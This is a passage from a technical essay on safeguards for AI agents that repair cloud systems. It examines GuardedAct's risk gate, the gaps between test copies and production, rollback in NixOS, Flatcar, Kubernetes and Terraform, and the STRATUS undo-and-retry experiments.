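Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed during the same incident. The reversibility score, r, depends only on the type of repair. It is 0.9 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting the rate of requests, 0.3 for shifting traffic, 0.2 for draining a service and 0.1 for a restart. Cai and colleagues set these scores using 30 hand-labelled past recoveries. A repair runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a human.

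If the model proposes a configuration rollback with the largest blast radius of any candidate, then B/Bmax = 1 and RC = 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the rollback runs. If it proposes a restart with half that blast radius, then RC = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the restart goes to a human, even though the simulation predicts that it would do less damage.

Under this formula, a configuration rollback never scores below 0.9, so at this threshold it always runs, whatever the simulation predicts. Because Bmax comes from the current incident, the score measures how a repair compares with the alternatives, not how dangerous it is. If only one of the model's proposed repairs has any predicted damage, its B equals Bmax and its RC equals r. The gate then passes that repair only if it is a configuration rollback, however large the predicted damage.

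Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network running in 30 Kubernetes pods (groups of one or more containers). They introduced five faults: an overloaded processor, a five-second delay in one service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit, and random delays between a service and its database. They ran 100 trials of each fault, 500 in total, and compared GuardedAct with three alternatives.

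| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Model limited to five action types, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services that the repair degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

GuardedAct caused much less collateral damage than direct execution, and more of the trials recovered. Simulation added about eight seconds per action, which seems a short delay for that improvement. But simulation accounts for only part of the improvement, since limiting the model to a short list of actions had already cut collateral damage to 14.2%. People also had to handle 35% of the actions. Cai and colleagues don't say who these people were or how long they took, and an average recovery time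 of 61 seconds leaves little time to read and consider a proposal.

Two of their follow-up experiments are also in tension. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky repairs going ahead and causing further failures. But loosening the gate by lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised recovery from 65% to 94%, while the harm rate rose from under 2% to 12%.

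Removing the gate should have the same effect as lowering the threshold all the way, since no repair can score below 0.1. At 0.3, the gate was sending only 5% of actions to people. Both results can be right only if letting through that last 5% cuts recovery from 94% to around 70%. That is possible, because those would be the riskiest restarts and drains, but it would be a remarkably sharp drop, and the paper reports no results for thresholds between 0 and 0.3. The evidence that a stricter gate reduces harm looks stronger than the evidence that it helps services recover.

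### What the copy leaves out

GuardedAct's stubs replay production's recent load but contain none of its software. If version 43 of the web service crashes on startup, a stub won't reveal it. A copy that a team builds with Nix has the same software as production but no customer traffic.

Some systems use both kinds of copy. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes an agent that helps networks recover from cyberattacks. The agent uses a simplified simulation to decide which server to deal with first, then tries the actual commands in a working replica. On a network of five servers, recovery took 15.1% less time on average than with leading language models alone. The system also had its own planner and a specially trained model, so we can't tell how much the replica contributed. Running the commands in a replica first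 should at least reveal any that don't work.

Neither kind of copy has live traffic. Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, studied 30 incidents, half of them from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. Eleven began when usage outgrew some limit, and engineers often hadn't known that the limit existed. In another case, a configuration change activated a new part of the program, which sent the datastore more work than it could handle. Raising our connection cap could easily do the same. (People tend to remember and publish dramatic incidents, so the proportions may not hold for everyday ones.)

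One answer is to test against production. *Preproduction Deploys* (2021) describes how the online education company Coursera runs the new version of one service alongside the real versions of everything else. This avoids cloning the whole system and captures most of production's behaviour, but the test traffic still differs from normal use. Coursera typically launches no more than two new degrees a month, while its tests create hundreds a day. The tests can also cause new kinds of production failure.

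A copy can also differ from production in its data. Dolstra and Hemel's method does not cover changeable data, such as most of what Linux keeps in /var. A fresh copy therefore starts with an empty or invented database unless somebody copies the customers' records into it. One of the incidents Sillito and Kutomi describe happened because a database had grown until its keys no longer fitted in the space allotted to them, a fault that a test database with a few thousand rows would not have revealed.

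Timing can make a good change fail in a test or a bad one pass, as with the Nix builds that failed once and then passed. A short test can also end before a reconciler like Flux undoes the repair, and if the copy has no reconciler, the conflict never appears.

Outside services can also make a copy behave differently from production. A copy of an online shop can't use the real payment company without charging real cards, so it has to use a test version, which may have different delays and limits. Some failures depend on conditions like these that nobody knew to reproduce. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) separates them from the failures that better testing would have caught.

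Differences in permissions between the copy and production are easy to overlook because teams have good reason to create them. An agent should have broad permissions in a disposable copy and much narrower ones in production. But then a repair can succeed in the copy and fail during the outage, as in Takayama's first test, where AWS's agent had the right plan but was not allowed to carry it out. Giving the copy production's credentials would be worse, because a command meant for the copy could then reach the real system.

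A staged release fills some of these gaps by exposing the new version to a few real customers first, but it can still miss a problem that appears only at full scale. Suppose each user connection opens one connection to the database, the database fails above 15,000 connections, and traffic fills every server to its cap. With ten servers at the old cap, the database receives 10,000 connections. If the pipeline replaces the servers one at a time, each replacement adds 1,000. The total reaches 15,000 after the fifth replacement, and the database fails on the sixth.

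## Atomic rollback: returning a whole system to an earlier version

When the database fails, six of the ten web servers have the new cap of 2,000 connections and four still have the old cap of 1,000. Nobody planned to run this mixture, and the team wants all ten back at 1,000. The third premise is that the team can undo the entire change.

Ideally, a rollback is atomic, which strictly requires two guarantees. If the power fails partway through, the system restarts entirely in the old version or entirely in the new one. While the rollback is under way, users never encounter a mixture of the two. A mechanism can provide the first guarantee without the second.

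Engineers have several ways to recover from a bad change, and they often call all of them rollback. In a true rollback, they return to a saved earlier version, for example by starting servers from the old image. If they restore a backup, they overwrite current data with an older copy and lose whatever customers have done since that copy was made. Compensation, such as a refund, offsets the original action but leaves it in place. Rolling forward means fixing the fault with a newer version.

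When a product advertises "undo", it matters which kind of rollback it offers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents, found only 27 that offered any kind. Even that count combines correcting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and, hardest of the three, reversing an outside effect such as a payment.

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a software release as a bundle of images, configuration files, database schemas (table layouts) and secrets, and a rollback of the whole system has to restore all of them. If the team keeps its connection cap in a central registry, starting the old image will bring back the old software but leave the cap at 2,000.

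### An in-place upgrade that stops halfway

Suppose an agent upgrades 100 packages on a live server and the disk fills up after the sixtieth. The server now has 60 new packages and 40 old ones, a combination that nobody has tested. Dolstra and Hemel explain that going back is hard because the upgrade has overwritten the old versions. The administrators can reinstall the old packages if they know which ones they had, or restore files from a backup if they know which ones to take.

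The usual way to avoid this is to prepare the new version beside the old one, then switch by changing something very small.

### NixOS: repointing a link

In NixOS, the small thing is a link, a file that points to another location on the disk. Dolstra, Löh and Pierron (2010), in *NixOS*, and Nix's *Profiles* describe how it works:

1. NixOS builds the new configuration in new directories, leaving the current one alone.
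2. It creates a numbered link to the result, called a generation. If the machine is running generation 42, the new one is 43.
3. It repoints the main link from generation 42 to generation 43, which Linux does in a single indivisible step.
4. It restarts the services that have changed.

To roll back, NixOS points the main link at generation 42 again and restarts the affected services.

A live switch repoints the link atomically but changes the running services in stages. According to NixOS's *What happens during a system switch?*, it stops some services, runs a script that sets up the new configuration, and then reloads, restarts and starts others. For a moment, an old database program may be running beside a new web server. If the machine crashes at that moment, it will still boot into either the entirely old version or the entirely new one. To avoid the temporary mixture, an administrator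 can have the new generation take effect only after a reboot, as *How To*, a post on the NixOS forum, recommends.

Either way, NixOS leaves behind whatever the services have written to disk, including their logs and databases.

NixOS can also activate a configuration without making it the default for the next boot. This would suit an agent that might lock itself out. If the agent's new firewall rule cuts off its access, restarting the machine restores the old rule.

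Keeping old generations takes little disk space if the changes between them are small. Dolstra and Hemel's example system took up 656 MiB. Changing a configuration file adds a few kilobytes, while changing a library that everything else uses can add another 656 MiB.

### Two copies of the operating system

Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers that run containers, has two disk partitions for its system software, USR-A and USR-B. The machine runs from one while the updater writes the new version to the other. The bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) chooses between them using three flags on each partition: a priority, the number of tries left, and whether that version has run successfully.

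| | USR-A, the old version | USR-B, the new version |
|---|---|---|
| The updater has written the new version | priority 1, no tries, successful | priority 2, one try, not yet successful |
| The machine restarts from USR-B | priority 1, no tries, successful | priority 2, no tries, not yet successful |
| USR-B has run for about two minutes | priority 1, no tries, successful | priority 2, no tries, successful |

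If the new version crashes within those two minutes, it has no tries left and no success mark, so the bootloader goes back to USR-A. The machine switches versions at the restart and never runs a mix of the two.

Android phones can use the same scheme, with extra precautions. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that the updater marks the spare copy as unbootable before writing to it, and checks the finished copy against its expected hash before making it active. After the restart, Android checks the system's integrity again before starting services that could make irreversible changes and so prevent a safe rollback.

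Flatcar's two-minute wait shows only that the machine starts and stays up that long. A new version that leaks memory and fails after an hour will already have been marked successful. Teams can make that mark depend on their own important services, which helps catch faults that appear early. Rollback also restores only the system software. Both versions share one partition for everything else, so a bad local setting or a damaged data file remains.

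After a Flatcar machine falls back to its previous version, its updater may retry the same update, and the machine can get stuck in a loop of reboots. Administrators have to turn off automatic updates to stop this loop, which resembles the one between an agent and a reconciler.

### Blue-green deployment: changing where the traffic goes

Flatcar and NixOS each switch a single machine. To switch several at once, a team can set up a second complete production environment. *Blue Green Deployment* (Fowler, 2010) calls the live environment blue and the new one green. The team tests green, then routes all requests to it. If something goes wrong, the team switches the router back to blue.

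Atomic switching would prevent the mixture of six and four in our example, but it also removes the chance to try a change on a few customers first. All ten servers would get the new cap at once, and under the same heavy traffic, connections to the database would reach 20,000 instead of 16,000. The outage would begin immediately, though changing the router back could end it almost as fast.

Whether all users switch versions at once depends on how the team routes traffic. AWS's *Amazon ECS blue/green service deployments workflow* describes a load balancer that moves all traffic immediately. Some teams instead change the DNS record, the public directory entry that translates a service's name into an address. Computers keep copies of these entries, and AWS's *Update DNS Routing with Amazon Route 53* warns that some users may stay with the previous environment after the switch. Thoughtworks points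 out that if the team replaces groups of servers behind a load balancer, both versions will receive requests for a while.

Switching back leaves behind the transactions that green handled, unless blue received them too.

Rollback also requires blue to still be running. AWS's container service keeps it running for a set "bake time" after the switch, then removes it because running both environments can double the resources in use. While both exist, an agent can keep examining green after customers have returned to blue. According to an older AWS guide, rolling back in place overwrites the faulty version, so nobody can debug it.

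### Kubernetes: going back one revision

A Kubernetes Deployment specifies how many copies of a service to run and contains the template used for every copy, including its image. When the template changes, Kubernetes records a new revision. The *kubectl rollout undo* command restores an earlier template.

Restoring the template takes a single write, but Kubernetes then has to replace the running containers, which it normally does gradually. Learnk8s' *How do you rollback deployments in Kubernetes?* shows an update that replaces one pod at a time. The rollback is therefore another gradual deployment, this time of the old version.

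The undo command restores only a Deployment's template, as a chapter on Deployments in a Manning book explains. Suppose an agent deploys a bad image and also raises the number of copies from 10 to 100. The command will restore the good image but leave the number of copies at 100. If the agent also changes a connection cap that is kept in a separate settings object, as is common, that change doesn't create a revision, so the command has no earlier version to restore.

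Kubernetes doesn't start the rollback by itself either. By default, Kubernetes marks an update as stalled after ten minutes without progress, according to its *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*. A person or another program then has to decide what to do.

### One machine can switch at once, but a fleet usually doesn't

An immutable deployment is atomic on a single Flatcar server, which changes version when it restarts, but not across ten servers that restart one after another. Suppose the load balancer sends each request to a random server while six run version 43 and four still run version 42. A customer who makes five requests has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.6^5 − 0.4^5) of reaching both versions. She won't notice if the versions differ only in their connection caps, but if version 43 stores shopping baskets in a format that version 42 can't read, her basket may disappear and reappear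 between requests.

A rollback can also temporarily increase the load on a database, depending on the order in which the pipeline replaces servers. Our failed database was receiving 16,000 connections. If the pipeline stops a new server before starting an old one, the total falls to 14,000 and then settles at 15,000, which the database can just handle. If it starts the old server first to avoid losing capacity, the total rises to 17,000 before falling to 15,000.

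### Reverting a Terraform file

Terraform offers less rollback support than any of these. When a team reverts its Terraform file to last week's version, Terraform produces a new plan. Applying that plan is another deployment, which can fail like the first.

HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, explains in *Apply Terraform configuration* that when an apply hits an error, Terraform reports the error, writes the changes made so far to the state file, and stops. It does not undo those changes, and the infrastructure may be left in an invalid state. HashiCorp tells users to fix the problem and apply again, which is rolling forward rather than back.

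Even a reversal that completes may not bring back the same resources. Suppose an agent's edit caused Terraform to destroy a server and create another. Reverting the edit creates a third server from the old configuration, without anything that was stored only on the first server's disk. If the edit deleted a database, reverting it normally creates an empty one.

HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* confirms that Terraform has no built-in rollback and suggests reverting the configuration or recovering an earlier state. An agent could easily misunderstand the second option, because restoring an old state file doesn't change the resources themselves and may leave Terraform with an incorrect record of them.

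After a partial apply, it can be hard to tell which version last worked. A reply in a HashiCorp forum thread, *Apply previous state file or undo plan*, suggests having Terraform store each commit's identifier only after every other resource has succeeded. The stored identifier then marks the last version Terraform applied in full. Without such a record, an agent that reads the latest commit may mistake a half-applied version for a good one.

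### Burgess and Couch: why a system may have no way back

Mark Burgess, who defended convergence in the argument over drift, also objects to the idea of rollback. In *On system rollback and totalised fields*, Burgess and Couch (2021) call the generic undo button a persistent myth. They distinguish a journal, which lists intended changes, from a history, which consists of snapshots of the system's actual states. The two correspond in a closed system, where only the changes in the journal happen. Real computers are open, because users, other programs and attackers also change them.

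To undo the changes recorded in a journal, you apply the inverse of each change in reverse order. Burgess and Couch prove that this restores the system's original state only if the system is closed and every change has an inverse.

Many ordinary configuration changes have no inverse. In their notation, slightly simplified, a change to a setting X has the form

X → aX + b

and to reverse it from the new value Y, you calculate (Y − b)/a. "Add 1,000 to the cap" has a = 1 and b = 1,000, so reversing it from 2,000 gives 1,000. "Set the cap to 2,000" has a = 0 and b = 2,000, so reversing it means dividing by zero. The command has erased the old value, and 2,000 is what you would see whether the cap had been 1,000 or 50.

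A snapshot solves this problem by storing the old value, but it can't close the system to outside influence. In one of Burgess and Couch's examples, somebody removes a firewall, a virus infects the machine, and putting the firewall back doesn't remove the virus. To undo everything, you would need to control every system the virus had reached, which might be much of the internet. They conclude that the only dependable remedy is to choose a state and set the system to it, whatever happened before, as CFEngine does.

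A team that replaces every server no longer needs an inverse for each change. To roll back an agent's edit, it starts servers from the old image instead of reversing the edit. In Burgess and Couch's terms, this sets the system to a chosen state, in this case an earlier one. Replacing the servers also removes any unrecorded changes inside them.

The objection about openness still applies to everything the team didn't replace, such as the database, the DNS records cached on customers' computers and other companies' services. A security certificate in the old image may also have expired. Burgess and Couch add that restoring part of a system can leave it in a state it has never been in and nobody intended. A likely example is last month's web server running against today's database.

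They also think an old state is an odd goal, because it may have little to do with what the system needs now. Our example supports this. The team raised the cap because the servers were rejecting customers, so returning it to 1,000 ends the database outage but brings the rejections back.

Their proofs follow almost directly from their definitions, and they don't show how often outside changes spoil a rollback in practice. A web server that stores no data will probably run fine on yesterday's image. I expect trouble mostly where versions share something that has since changed.

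### Noticing the fault, blaming the right change and keeping the old version

Even a perfect rollback mechanism helps only if something triggers it. AWS's *Automate rollbacks for Amazon ECS rolling deployments with CloudWatch alarms* notes that a deployment may need rolling back even when all its containers are healthy, for example because it responds more slowly than before. An alarm can trigger the rollback automatically, but it detects only problems that affect the metrics someone chose to monitor. An agent that checks its repair for two minutes and then ends its session will miss a slow memory leak.

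Once someone notices the fault, they have to work out which change caused it. By default, the undo commands in NixOS and Kubernetes go back to the previous version, which may have the same fault. In *Rolling back a channel*, a NixOS user who had hit this problem prefers to boot into older generations, check that one works, and only then make it the default.

Rollback gets harder when an agent makes many changes. If the agent deploys a new version every 15 minutes and a fault takes two hours to appear, about eight more versions will have followed the bad one. Returning to the version before the fault also removes the changes made in those eight, including any repairs the service needs. The agent could remove only the bad change and build a new version from the rest, but that is rolling forward to a combination nobody has run.

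The old version may also be unavailable. Flatcar's spare partition holds only one old version. Nix's documentation recommends periodically deleting old generations to free disk space. RAUC, an update tool, can block versions older than a set minimum, and its documentation acknowledges that a team may then have to repackage the old software under a new version number.

According to Learnk8s, Kubernetes keeps the last ten revisions by default, and GitOps teams commonly keep none. Ten revisions cover about ten weeks for a team that deploys once a week, but only two and a half hours for an agent that deploys every 15 minutes.

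## Undo and retry: an experiment with agents that repair cloud services

An agent that can undo its own changes does less lasting damage when it makes a bad repair, and its next attempt doesn't have to start from the mess the last one left. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a repair system around this idea and measured how many faults it could still fix with undo switched off.

### Four agents, two of which can make changes

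STRATUS divides the work among four agents. A detection agent notices the failure, a diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause, a mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. Ordinary code, not a language model, decides which agent runs next, so the mitigation and undo agents never make changes at the same time.

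The mitigation agent also works under restrictions. It can't delete a namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster, with everything in it), open an interactive session or chain commands together. Every change it makes must be reversible. If a command can't be undone, STRATUS either refuses it or converts it into one that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

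### When to keep a repair and when to undo it

STRATUS needs a number that tells it whether the system got better or worse. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability, for example), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

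The mitigation agent works in transactions, which are groups of commands that STRATUS keeps or undoes together:

1. It records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs its commands, up to a limit of K = 20.
3. It measures severity again. If severity has not risen, it commits, meaning that the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity between transactions never exceeds its value when the failure was first detected, which they call b. They assume that only one agent writes at a time, undo restores the recorded state exactly, and no transaction runs more than 20 commands.

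The proof is by induction. At the start, severity is b, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at some point between transactions, when severity is m, with m ≤ b. If an agent only reads, severity stays at m. If the mitigation agent runs a transaction and commits it, the new severity is at most m, because that is the condition for committing. If it runs a transaction and the undo agent reverses it, severity returns to exactly m. In every case severity is still at most b, so the claim holds after any number of steps.

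The limit of 20 commands only keeps each transaction short and doesn't affect this argument. Chen and colleagues chose it because extra steps stopped helping much after about 15.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to repair a service that starts at severity 15. It stops all copies of the service, switches to a new image and starts three copies again, but the new image doesn't work. Severity climbs to 24 and then 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, the undo agent restores the old description, which returns severity to 15. The agent can then try a different repair.

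In another illustration, a successful upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. A system that stopped as soon as severity rose would have abandoned this repair halfway. STRATUS evaluates only the end result, so the agent can attempt repairs that temporarily increase severity.

Beyond the three assumptions, the proof requires that only the agents change the system. Burgess and Couch would call such a system closed. If a machine fails between two transactions, severity can rise above b without the agent causing it. If a machine fails during a transaction, STRATUS may undo a good repair. If an unrelated problem clears up during a transaction, STRATUS may keep a bad one.

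This could matter a lot when faults overlap. In the SRE-Marathon benchmark, Tian and colleagues had about six faults active at once on average. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have belonged to more than one fault. It would be hard to tell from the number of alerts whether one particular repair had worked.

### Why undo is cheap on Kubernetes

STRATUS relies on Kubernetes' reconciler for most of the work of undoing a change. Before each change, it saves the current description of whatever the change will affect on a stack. To undo the changes, it takes the descriptions off the stack one at a time, newest first, until the stack is empty. It gives each one back to Kubernetes, which works out the necessary steps.

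Suppose the agent deletes a pod and then edits a Deployment twice. The undo agent restores the Deployment to its state before the second edit, then to its state before the first, and then restores the pod. If it restored the two Deployment states in the opposite order, the first edit would remain.

Each saved description is a snapshot in Burgess and Couch's sense, so the undo agent never has to work out an inverse and needs very little intelligence. It is a language model instructed to call a rollback tool until nothing is left to roll back.

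STRATUS uses the declarative half of immutable infrastructure, a platform that can return to an earlier description on request. It doesn't need an image pipeline or a Git repository. It edits the live cluster through kubectl, so any repair it keeps is drift, and a reconciler like Flux might revert it.

A problem involving a hotel-booking application shows how undo helps. Somebody has redeployed the application without its storage classes, which are settings that tell Kubernetes what kind of disk to create, and six databases can't start. In a run that Chen and colleagues print, the agent works out that a storage class is missing and creates one, but it names the wrong disk provider. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to that field after creation, so it would have rejected the correction if the agent had just tried again. The undo agent deleted the faulty storage class, so the next attempt could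 create it afresh. STRATUS solved the problem in 14 minutes and 152 steps, for $6.70.

In the same run, the faulty storage class was useless but hadn't raised severity, so it would have stayed under the commit rule. STRATUS removed it because the application still didn't work. The experiment therefore tests a stricter policy than the one in the proof. The agent goes back to the start after every attempt that fails to fix the problem, even if the attempt made nothing worse.

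### Nine repairs with undo, three without

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Both run live cloud applications, break them in known ways and check whether an agent has repaired them. AIOpsLab has 13 repair problems, including wrong network ports and missing database permissions, and ITBench has 18. (Several people worked on both STRATUS and one of the benchmarks.)

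They also ran two reduced versions to find out how much undo contributed. One retried without undoing anything, so each attempt began where the last had ended. The other made only one attempt. All three versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | AIOpsLab problems solved (of 13) | Average time on AIOpsLab | Average cost on AIOpsLab | ITBench problems solved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 | 812 s | $0.88 | 9 |
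| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 s | $0.93 | 9 |
| One attempt | 2 | 73 s | $0.16 | 2 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying was almost useless to STRATUS without undo. The version without undo also took more time and cost slightly more than the full version, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference in their results. The best competing agent solved six problems. STRATUS could retry up to nine times, and it needed at least one retry on more than 80% of the problems and at least five on more than 30%.

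I find this result fairly convincing evidence that undo helped on these 13 problems, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps in general. If the three problems solved without undo are among the nine solved with it, the two versions differ on six problems, and the agent solved all six only with undo. If undo made no difference, that would be about as likely as tossing six heads in a row, or 1 in 64.

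However, the results were very sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The ablation (the comparison with parts of the system removed) used a temperature of 0, the best of the five that Chen and colleagues tried. The full version of STRATUS solved 69% of the problems at 0 and between 33% and 56% at the other four temperatures. The lowest of these results isn't far above the 23% that the version without undo solved.

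Small samples have misled researchers in this field before. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether records of past incidents help a repair agent, and found that their early samples had overstated the effects about threefold.

### Eight problems that a restart could fix

STRATUS solved the same number of ITBench problems with undo switched off. Chen and colleagues explain that in eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected pod restarted, because the program causing the fault didn't recognise the new pod. STRATUS learned to restart failing pods one by one until the alerts cleared. Eight of its nine successes seem to have come this way.

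These conditions strongly favor replacement, because Kubernetes starts a fresh copy of the container and the fault stays in the old one. In real systems, a fault in the image or the configuration would come back with the new copy. Chen and colleagues say the strategy may not work on persistent faults.

A restart also leaves little to undo. Many of the agent's other mistakes on ITBench, such as switching a container to an image that didn't exist, were easy to correct without undo. The agent fixed that one on its next attempt. Chen and colleagues argue that undo still matters because a harmful change that triggers no alert could otherwise remain in the system. That is plausible, but an undo system that relies on alerts could easily miss such a change too. If the alerts clear and the service responds, STRATUS treats the repair as successful and keeps everything the agent did in that last attempt.

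The evidence for undo therefore comes from AIOpsLab's 13 problems. The ITBench results support retrying, which raised the number of problems solved from two to nine, but in most of those retries the agent was looking for the right pod to restart.

### What customers experience during a repair

The proof covers severity between transactions, but customers also experience what happens inside a transaction, even though the other agents can't see it. Suppose STRATUS makes nine attempts like the one with the bad image, and each keeps severity at 30 for two minutes before the undo agent restores it to 15. The guarantee would hold throughout, but customers would have 18 minutes of much worse service than if STRATUS had done nothing.

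Tian and colleagues measured this kind of harm for other repair agents. They counted the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds during a whole run, and compared the total with a run in which no agent intervened. Four of the nine agents that used a language model increased the harm by 24% to 50% with Kimi K2.5, but the same four reduced it by roughly 7% to 23% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The study didn't test STRATUS, so we don't know whether it would have behaved like these four.

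Undo can't recover lost time either. In one of their runs, a service received a bad image, and an agent rolled it back three minutes later. In another run with the same type of fault, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first made two useless configuration changes and attempted a third change, which the benchmark blocked. It made the right rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. An undo system could have reversed the two useless changes, but customers would still have waited for the repair.

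One way to limit the harm is to undo changes sooner. The system that Odmark and colleagues built takes a snapshot before a change, watches the service for some seconds afterwards and restores the snapshot if the service gets worse. After two reversals in the same incident, a human has to review the third attempt. Undoing changes this early would cut short the bad-image repair. It might also cut short the successful upgrade that went from 15 to 22 before falling to 11, a kind of repair that STRATUS's longer transactions allow.

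### STRATUS with newer models

GPT-4o was already an old model when STRATUS was presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. A better model might need undo less, because it makes fewer mistakes, or benefit from it more, because it learns more from each failed attempt.

The closest thing to a follow-up is SREGym, whose team overlaps with STRATUS's. Clark and colleagues ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on each of SREGym's 90 problems. They compared it with Claude Code, which used the same model but lacked STRATUS's undo mechanism. They then repeated the test with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another pod crashing and restarting.

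| Share of faults repaired | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 problems, no noise | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90 problems, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 13 problems with new kinds of failure, no noise | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| 13 problems with new kinds of failure, with noise | 30.8% | 76.9% |

STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the faults with Sonnet, more than any other agent, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to undo and retry. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the lead over Claude Code was about eight runs out of 270, which could easily be chance, and they didn't test STRATUS with undo switched off. The choice of model mattered far more, since STRATUS repaired only 40.4% of the faults with Kimi K2.5.

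There is better evidence that retrying helps an agent recover from a wrong diagnosis. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet averaged 3.8 attempts when its first diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. It still repaired 62% of the faults it had misdiagnosed, compared with 54% for Claude Code.

Noise reversed this advantage. STRATUS made fewer attempts with noise, about 1.6 after a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time, and they think it was spending longer on investigation, which would leave less of its 30 minutes for retries. Unrelated crashes could in theory make STRATUS discard good repairs and start again, but that would have increased the number of attempts.

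### Can the agent rely on undo?

In the proof, undo restores the recorded state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in real systems, particularly when an application has its own data or interacts with the outside world. They don't report how often STRATUS's undo restored everything.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) tests recovery methods directly. Several worked as expected, but there were exceptions, including one in Git when a merge was in progress. The paper concludes that having an undo command isn't enough reason to let an agent act alone. The agent also needs a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested recovery method, and protection for any work done since.

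STRATUS is weakest on that last requirement. Its lock stops its own agents from writing at the same time, but doesn't stop a human engineer or an autoscaler. Suppose the agent changes a service's image, and an engineer raises the number of copies from 10 to 20 to handle a surge in traffic while the agent is checking the result. If undo then restores the whole saved description, it also erases the engineer's change.

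*CoAgent* (2026) addresses the related problem of several agents writing at once. It notes that it may be too late to work out a reversal after a command has run, because the command may have destroyed the information needed. Each tool in the system therefore has one part that saves whatever the reversal will need, a second that makes the change, and a third that can reverse it. A tool whose action can't be reversed, such as making a payment, has to wait until the agents ahead of it have committed.

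A human could also check how an action would be undone before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps in advance and shows them to the person approving the action, whereas STRATUS decides whether to undo an action afterward, based on its result.

Even a perfect undo only returns STRATUS to the broken system it started with. If a bad release caused the outage, it is better to roll back to the last version that worked. In *ARBITER* (2026), a Kubernetes repair agent did this in all ten test runs with a slow release, choosing an image known to be good rather than simply the previous revision. In the five runs where the release was slow without overloading the processor, the rollback took about 80 seconds, and the service then handled 398 requests per second. With Kubernetes' autoscaler instead, which didn't react to the problem, the service handled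 only 183. Ten runs of one kind of fault are too few to establish how reliable the agent is, but they show how much a simple rollback can achieve when the release is the problem.

None of these studies compared a declarative platform with a non-declarative one. STRATUS ran only on Kubernetes, so the ablation shows the value of undo but not how much the platform helped by making undo easy. Separating the two effects would require giving the same agent the same faults on ordinary servers, with an undo system built for them. The three-part tools in *CoAgent* suggest that this is possible, but a person or another agent would have to write a reversal for every tool. On Kubernetes, saving and restoring descriptions covers most of the changes an agent is likely to make.

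## Data and outside effects that rollback does not restore

A saved Kubernetes description doesn't contain the customers' bookings. If an agent deletes a database's storage and the team restores the description, the database comes back empty. For most companies the data matters more than the servers, so this case counts against the fourth premise, that rollback covers what matters.

Immutable designs deliberately keep data off the servers, as Morris recommended, so that it survives when a server is lost. Servers are easy to replace because anyone with the image can start another. Data such as bookings may exist nowhere else, and the team still edits it in place, perhaps thousands of times a day. Replacing all ten of a company's web servers might take minutes, but if an agent wrecks the database, the company is no better off than one that edits its servers by hand.

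### Four kinds of effect

What an agent does to a system can be replaceable, restorable from a copy, compensable or final.

| Kind of effect | Example | What the team can do | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable | A broken web server | Start another from the image | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restorable from a copy | A deleted database | Load a backup | Changes made since the backup |
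| Compensable | A customer charged twice | Refund the second charge | The customer's time, and perhaps her goodwill |
| Final | A password posted in public | Change the password | The secrecy of whatever it has already opened |

The same command can belong in different rows. A deleted volume is restorable only if a good backup exists elsewhere. A company can refund a charge to its own customer, but a payment to a stranger who keeps the money is final. It can follow a mistaken email with a correction, but it can't take back what people have already read. Brown and Patterson noted in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, a 2002 paper on undo for system operators, that the line between recoverable and non-recoverable changes is hard to draw.

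This is a problem for any safeguard that rates actions by type. GuardedAct gives every configuration rollback the same high reversibility score, but whether a rollback is safe can depend on what has happened to the database since the configuration changed.

### Rolling back across a dropped column

Suppose a shop's database has a customers table with a phone number column. Version 1 of the web service reads and writes that column. Version 2 keeps phone numbers in a new contact details table, and its release includes a script that copies the numbers across and drops the old column. After the release, version 2 crashes whenever somebody pays with a gift card, so an agent rolls the application back to version 1.

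1. New servers start from the old image, exactly as they should.
2. A customer opens her account page, and version 1 asks the database for her name and phone number.
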